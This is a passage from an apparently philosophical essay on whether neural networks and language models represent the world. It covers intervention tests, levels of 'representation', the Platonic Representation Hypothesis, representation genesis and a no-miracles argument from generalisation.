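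Geiger and colleagues suggest that an intermediate state can inherit content from the corresponding variable in the algorithm if the inputs and outputs already have content. For example, if the name of a square in the input represents a square on a board, the intermediate state may represent a disc there. But this doesn't settle the question either, because we would first have to explain how the name represents the square *for the network*.

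### Two language models that pass half the test

Two of the 2026 language-model experiments described earlier fail in opposite ways. In one, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could change Llama's answer to a sum by swapping the apparent carry, but deleting it made little difference. Harding's framework includes both kinds of intervention, and here their results conflict.

The deletion is the better guide in this case, because a swap can introduce a signal that the model doesn't normally have there. In the film network, for example, a badly chosen swap meant to change only h₂ might also alter h₁ and so change the recommendation. Researchers should be able to detect this by checking Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone, but only if they have a probe for the property that changed.

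Yavuz's experiment with capital cities has the reverse problem. The model depended on the 12 units, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. Units can be essential without representing the city, just as a calculator needs a constant voltage that doesn't represent any number.

### Does one definition suit everyone?

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describe three levels at which researchers use the word "representation", rather than trying to agree on a definition. At the first, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. At the second, the information must also be useful or in a usable format. At the third, the system must use the information. They don't consider the third level more correct than the first,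 because each suits different research.

This seems right as a description of how scientists talk, and it would prevent some pointless arguments. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task needs to know only what they contain. Problems arise when someone establishes a claim at the first level but draws a conclusion at the third. Goldstein and Levinstein say that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. That is true, but on the same assumption there is no special barrier for h₂ either.

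Baker and colleagues also show that the level affects what counts as an error. Suppose a brain area responds to electrical outlets as it does to faces. At the first level, it correctly represents "face or outlet". We can call the response to an outlet a mistake only if we assume that the area's task is to find faces. Baker and colleagues concede that the second level gives no way to settle disagreements about the task. Selected function is one possible way to settle them, and Baker and colleagues note that some researchers at the third level ask whether selection supported a state's causal role.

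They add that a system can misuse good information. Someone wearing prism glasses, which shift the image, reaches to one side of an object even though her visual system carries enough information to locate it. It is unclear whether her visual state misrepresents the location or the part that controls reaching misreads that state. A probe trained on people wearing the glasses would decode the location correctly, so it would not reveal the error.

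Landau and Keren accept the engineers' use of "representation" but object when researchers draw philosophical conclusions from it. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that large networks trained in different ways develop similar representations because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence for it is that when one network treats two inputs as similar, another tends to as well. Landau and Keren reply that this match can't show what either network represents, since both could be correlated with the same wrong thing.

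Landau and Keren also report a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for model size, much of the similarity disappeared, though some local similarity remained. Researchers can also find accidental correlations when they search for a meaningful unit. If each of 1,000 irrelevant units has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test, about 10 will pass. To support stronger claims, Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the vehicles, explain how these contribute to success and failure, and describe their causal role. These requirements are close to the steps in the table above. Landau and Keren also demand that a theory fix a single content, which may be too strong if Bergman is right that some contents are indeterminate.

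In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a system that represents nothing could come to represent anything. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which capture regularities in data, from states that a system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they are about. States of the second kind must stand for something, their content must matter to how the system uses them, and they must be able to misrepresent. Language models clearly have statistical encodings, but Wu doubts that they clearly have states of the second kind. Wu argues that the main theories of mind, including teleosemantics, can't explain how a system first comes to have such states, because at some point they all assume a system that already represents.

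The distinction is useful, but the charge of circularity seems weaker against selected function. The claim that training favoured h₁ because it made the output match the ratings doesn't assume that anything in the network represented a film. A theory that adds a further relation and calls the result content may be wrong about content, but it isn't circular. Wu could reply that this gives us only a statistical encoding with a history. A defender of selected function would then have to say what "sensitive to content" requires beyond responding to the right differences for the right historical reasons. If it requires that content itself causally affect the activations, brains may not satisfy it either.

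Wu's condition on misrepresentation is stricter than Harding's because the system must detect the failure through its own organisation, and an outside observer's judgement isn't enough. During training, a program measures the network's errors by calculating the loss and uses it to change the weights, but that program isn't part of the network. Once training ends, the film network cannot detect that it has recommended a bad film. Whether it can misrepresent in Wu's sense therefore depends on whether we count the training program as part of the system. This question doesn't arise for selected function, because a heart can malfunction without detecting that it has.

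### Would generalisation be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that Harding's criteria may not be enough to show that activations are about the world. They therefore adapt Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. In their version, a trained network often does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, and this would be surprising if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of the world. They point out that training data inherit structure from the world, and that networks trained on randomised data can memorise the data but don't generalise.

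The Othello network illustrates the argument well. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all, so memorisation can't explain its success with new games. A state that tracks the board position would explain it, and the interventions confirm that the network has such a state.

Without interventions, the argument is weaker, because it depends on how common networks that correspond to the world in the relevant way were to begin with. Suppose 1 in 100 of the networks that training might produce corresponds to the world in this way, all of these generalise, and 5 per cent of the others generalise too. Out of 10,000 networks, 100 would generalise because they correspond to the world and 495 would generalise without corresponding to it, so a network that generalised would have only a 17 per cent chance of corresponding to the world. If half of all networks corresponded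 to it, the chance would be 95 per cent. Nobody knows which starting figure is closer to the truth. Philosophers of science have made the same objection to Putnam's argument.

Bas van Fraassen offered a different explanation of success in science, based on selection. Scientists abandon theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones succeed, just as it is no miracle that surviving mice run from cats. Developers also discard networks that do badly on new examples, which explains why the networks in use generalise but not what enables any one of them to do so. A mouse runs from a cat because of something in its eyes and brain, and selection explains why mice have it. A defender of the argument can accept both explanations.

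The network's internal states may still correspond to something less interesting than we hoped. If 98 per cent of reviews are sincere, a network that follows positive wording will judge 98 per cent of new reviews correctly without tracking the critic's opinion. Its reliance on wording explains both its success and its failure on the sarcastic reviews. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. So generalisation is evidence that a network has picked up *some* regularity, and that evidence is stronger when the new inputs differ more from the old ones.

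The argument also applies to the whole network, whereas claims about representation usually concern a part of it. The film network generalises perfectly, and h₂ corresponds perfectly to the tense of the review, but that correspondence has nothing to do with the network's generalisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structures, from which we could learn which parts matter. Méloux and colleagues' results with tiny networks count against this, since many explanations fitted a single network perfectly, and all of them make the network's success equally unsurprising.
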